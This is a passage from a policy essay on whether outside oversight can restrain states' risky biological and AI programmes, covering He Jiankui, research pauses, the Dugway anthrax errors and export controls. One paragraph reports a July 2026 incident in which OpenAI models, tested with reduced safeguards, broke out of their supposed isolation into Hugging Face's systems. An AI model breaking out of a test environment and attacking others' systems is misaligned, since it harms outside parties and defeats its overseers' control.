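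The case mainly shows the state restraining a scientist, and gives little evidence that public oversight can restrain the state. Journalists and scientists exposed the project, and public anger probably made the government act faster. But the government controlled the investigation, held the trial behind closed doors and decided who was responsible. The American medical news site STAT reported in 2019 that He Jiankui's own documents listed Chinese state bodies among his funders. This conflicts with the official finding that he had raised the money himself, and no independent inquiry in China could settle the matter.

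The 2026 regulation binds part of the state, since most leading Chinese hospitals are public. But China's Biosecurity Law lets the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, write separate rules for military work in line with the law's principles. Outsiders know little about how the commission applies them. The US State Department has repeatedly raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes, while Beijing denies having a biological weapons programme.

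China's Communist Party investigates its own military. In 2024 it expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, after a purge that also reached the forces in charge of the country's missiles. Such investigations can uncover waste and disloyalty, but the investigators answer to the Party's leaders and rarely publish their evidence. They are therefore unlikely to stop a dangerous project that those leaders want.

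### Whether oversight costs a state its lead

Vice-President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The same argument can be made against reviews of a state's own programmes.

The US government also caused real delays when it suspended funding for risky virus research between October 2014 and December 2017. *Nature* reported that the suspension stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. The other eleven were paused for three years, which was a serious loss.

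The delay depends greatly on how well the government runs the review. A 90-day review would take up about 5 per cent of a five-year project. The current pause had lasted more than 18 months by late November 2026, or almost a third of such a project. Most of that time passed while officials wrote rules and prepared guidance, so a working review body would have delayed these researchers much less.

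We can learn little about national leads from either pause, since they affected a few dozen projects and nobody has shown that a rival state gained from them. Abiri cites a 2017 review of research on environmental rules, which found that the rules generally had little effect on competitiveness and could encourage innovation in cleaner technology. But a factory delayed a few months by a permit can still sell the same product later, while a state that fears its rival will get a decisive weapon first may not be able to make up the time. The strategic claim is therefore plausible in an extreme race, but there is little direct evidence for it.

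### What secret programmes hide

The evidence that oversight catches errors and waste consists mainly of individual cases. Truman's committee cost less than $1 million and is often said to have saved the country $10 billion or more, though such estimates rest on guesses about what would have happened without it. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent live anthrax to dozens of laboratories over more than a decade because staff believed they had killed the bacteria. The Army's own checks missed the mistake, which was discovered in 2015 when a private laboratory in Maryland found live bacteria in a sample.

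The value of outside checkers is easy to illustrate. If each of n people has an independent chance q of noticing a fault, the chance that everyone misses it is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − q)^n

If each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault, five reviewers will all miss it 59 per cent of the time, but fifty will all miss it only 0.5 per cent of the time. Real reviewers often miss the same faults, so the benefit of adding more is smaller, but including people from outside the organisation reduces this problem.

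Discovering an AI accident can depend on outsiders, as it did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated, and the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its models were probably responsible. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and reject the popular claim that the models had "gone rogue". If a secret state laboratory had made the same mistake, the victim might never have learned who attacked it, and other developers could not have learned from the accident.

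Secret programmes can still work well. The CIA's U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, less than a year after President Eisenhower approved it, and the project cost less than planned. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons enterprise, also escaped public scrutiny but wasted huge sums.

A fair comparison would need a list of all secret projects, including those that quietly failed, and no such list exists. The case for outside checks is stronger on accidents than on speed, because Dugway and OpenAI both missed serious problems that outsiders then found.

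### What export controls leave untouched

Export controls can limit how much a state builds, but they have almost no effect on how safely it builds. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger from AI lies in how developers deploy and contain their models. A laboratory with 10,000 chips can isolate its tests as poorly as one with 100,000. The smaller laboratory will run fewer large experiments and so have fewer chances of an accident, but having fewer chips does not make its staff more careful.

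Controls on biological equipment can make work less safe. The Australia Group's lists include some safety cabinets and other containment equipment, because weapons programmes need them too. If a supplier refuses to sell a cabinet to a laboratory that already has a dangerous microbe, the work may continue with worse protection. Licensing officers can avoid this by approving sales to laboratories they trust, but those would not include a secret state laboratory.

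The controls may also push work into secrecy. DeepSeek disclosed the chips it used for its V3 model, but outsiders had to infer the hardware behind a newer model from traces in its weights. A company that relies on restricted chips has good reason to say nothing about them. Commercial rivalry is another possible cause, since American laboratories also publish less than they used to. The November 2026 limits on rented chips could further reduce what foreign governments can see if Chinese developers respond by moving work from Malaysian data centres to sites inside China.

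Supporters of export controls can answer that a lead gives the leading country time to be careful. If the controls added five months to the American lead, a laboratory could spend those months testing a model and still release it first. Without the extra time, it might skip the tests to avoid falling behind. This is a good argument for wanting a lead, but someone still has to make the laboratory test. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI, and that month he chose a voluntary accord over binding rules.

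A larger American lead would not make Chinese laboratories more careful. A government that is falling behind has more reason to shorten its tests, and if the work is secret, few people outside the government will be able to object.
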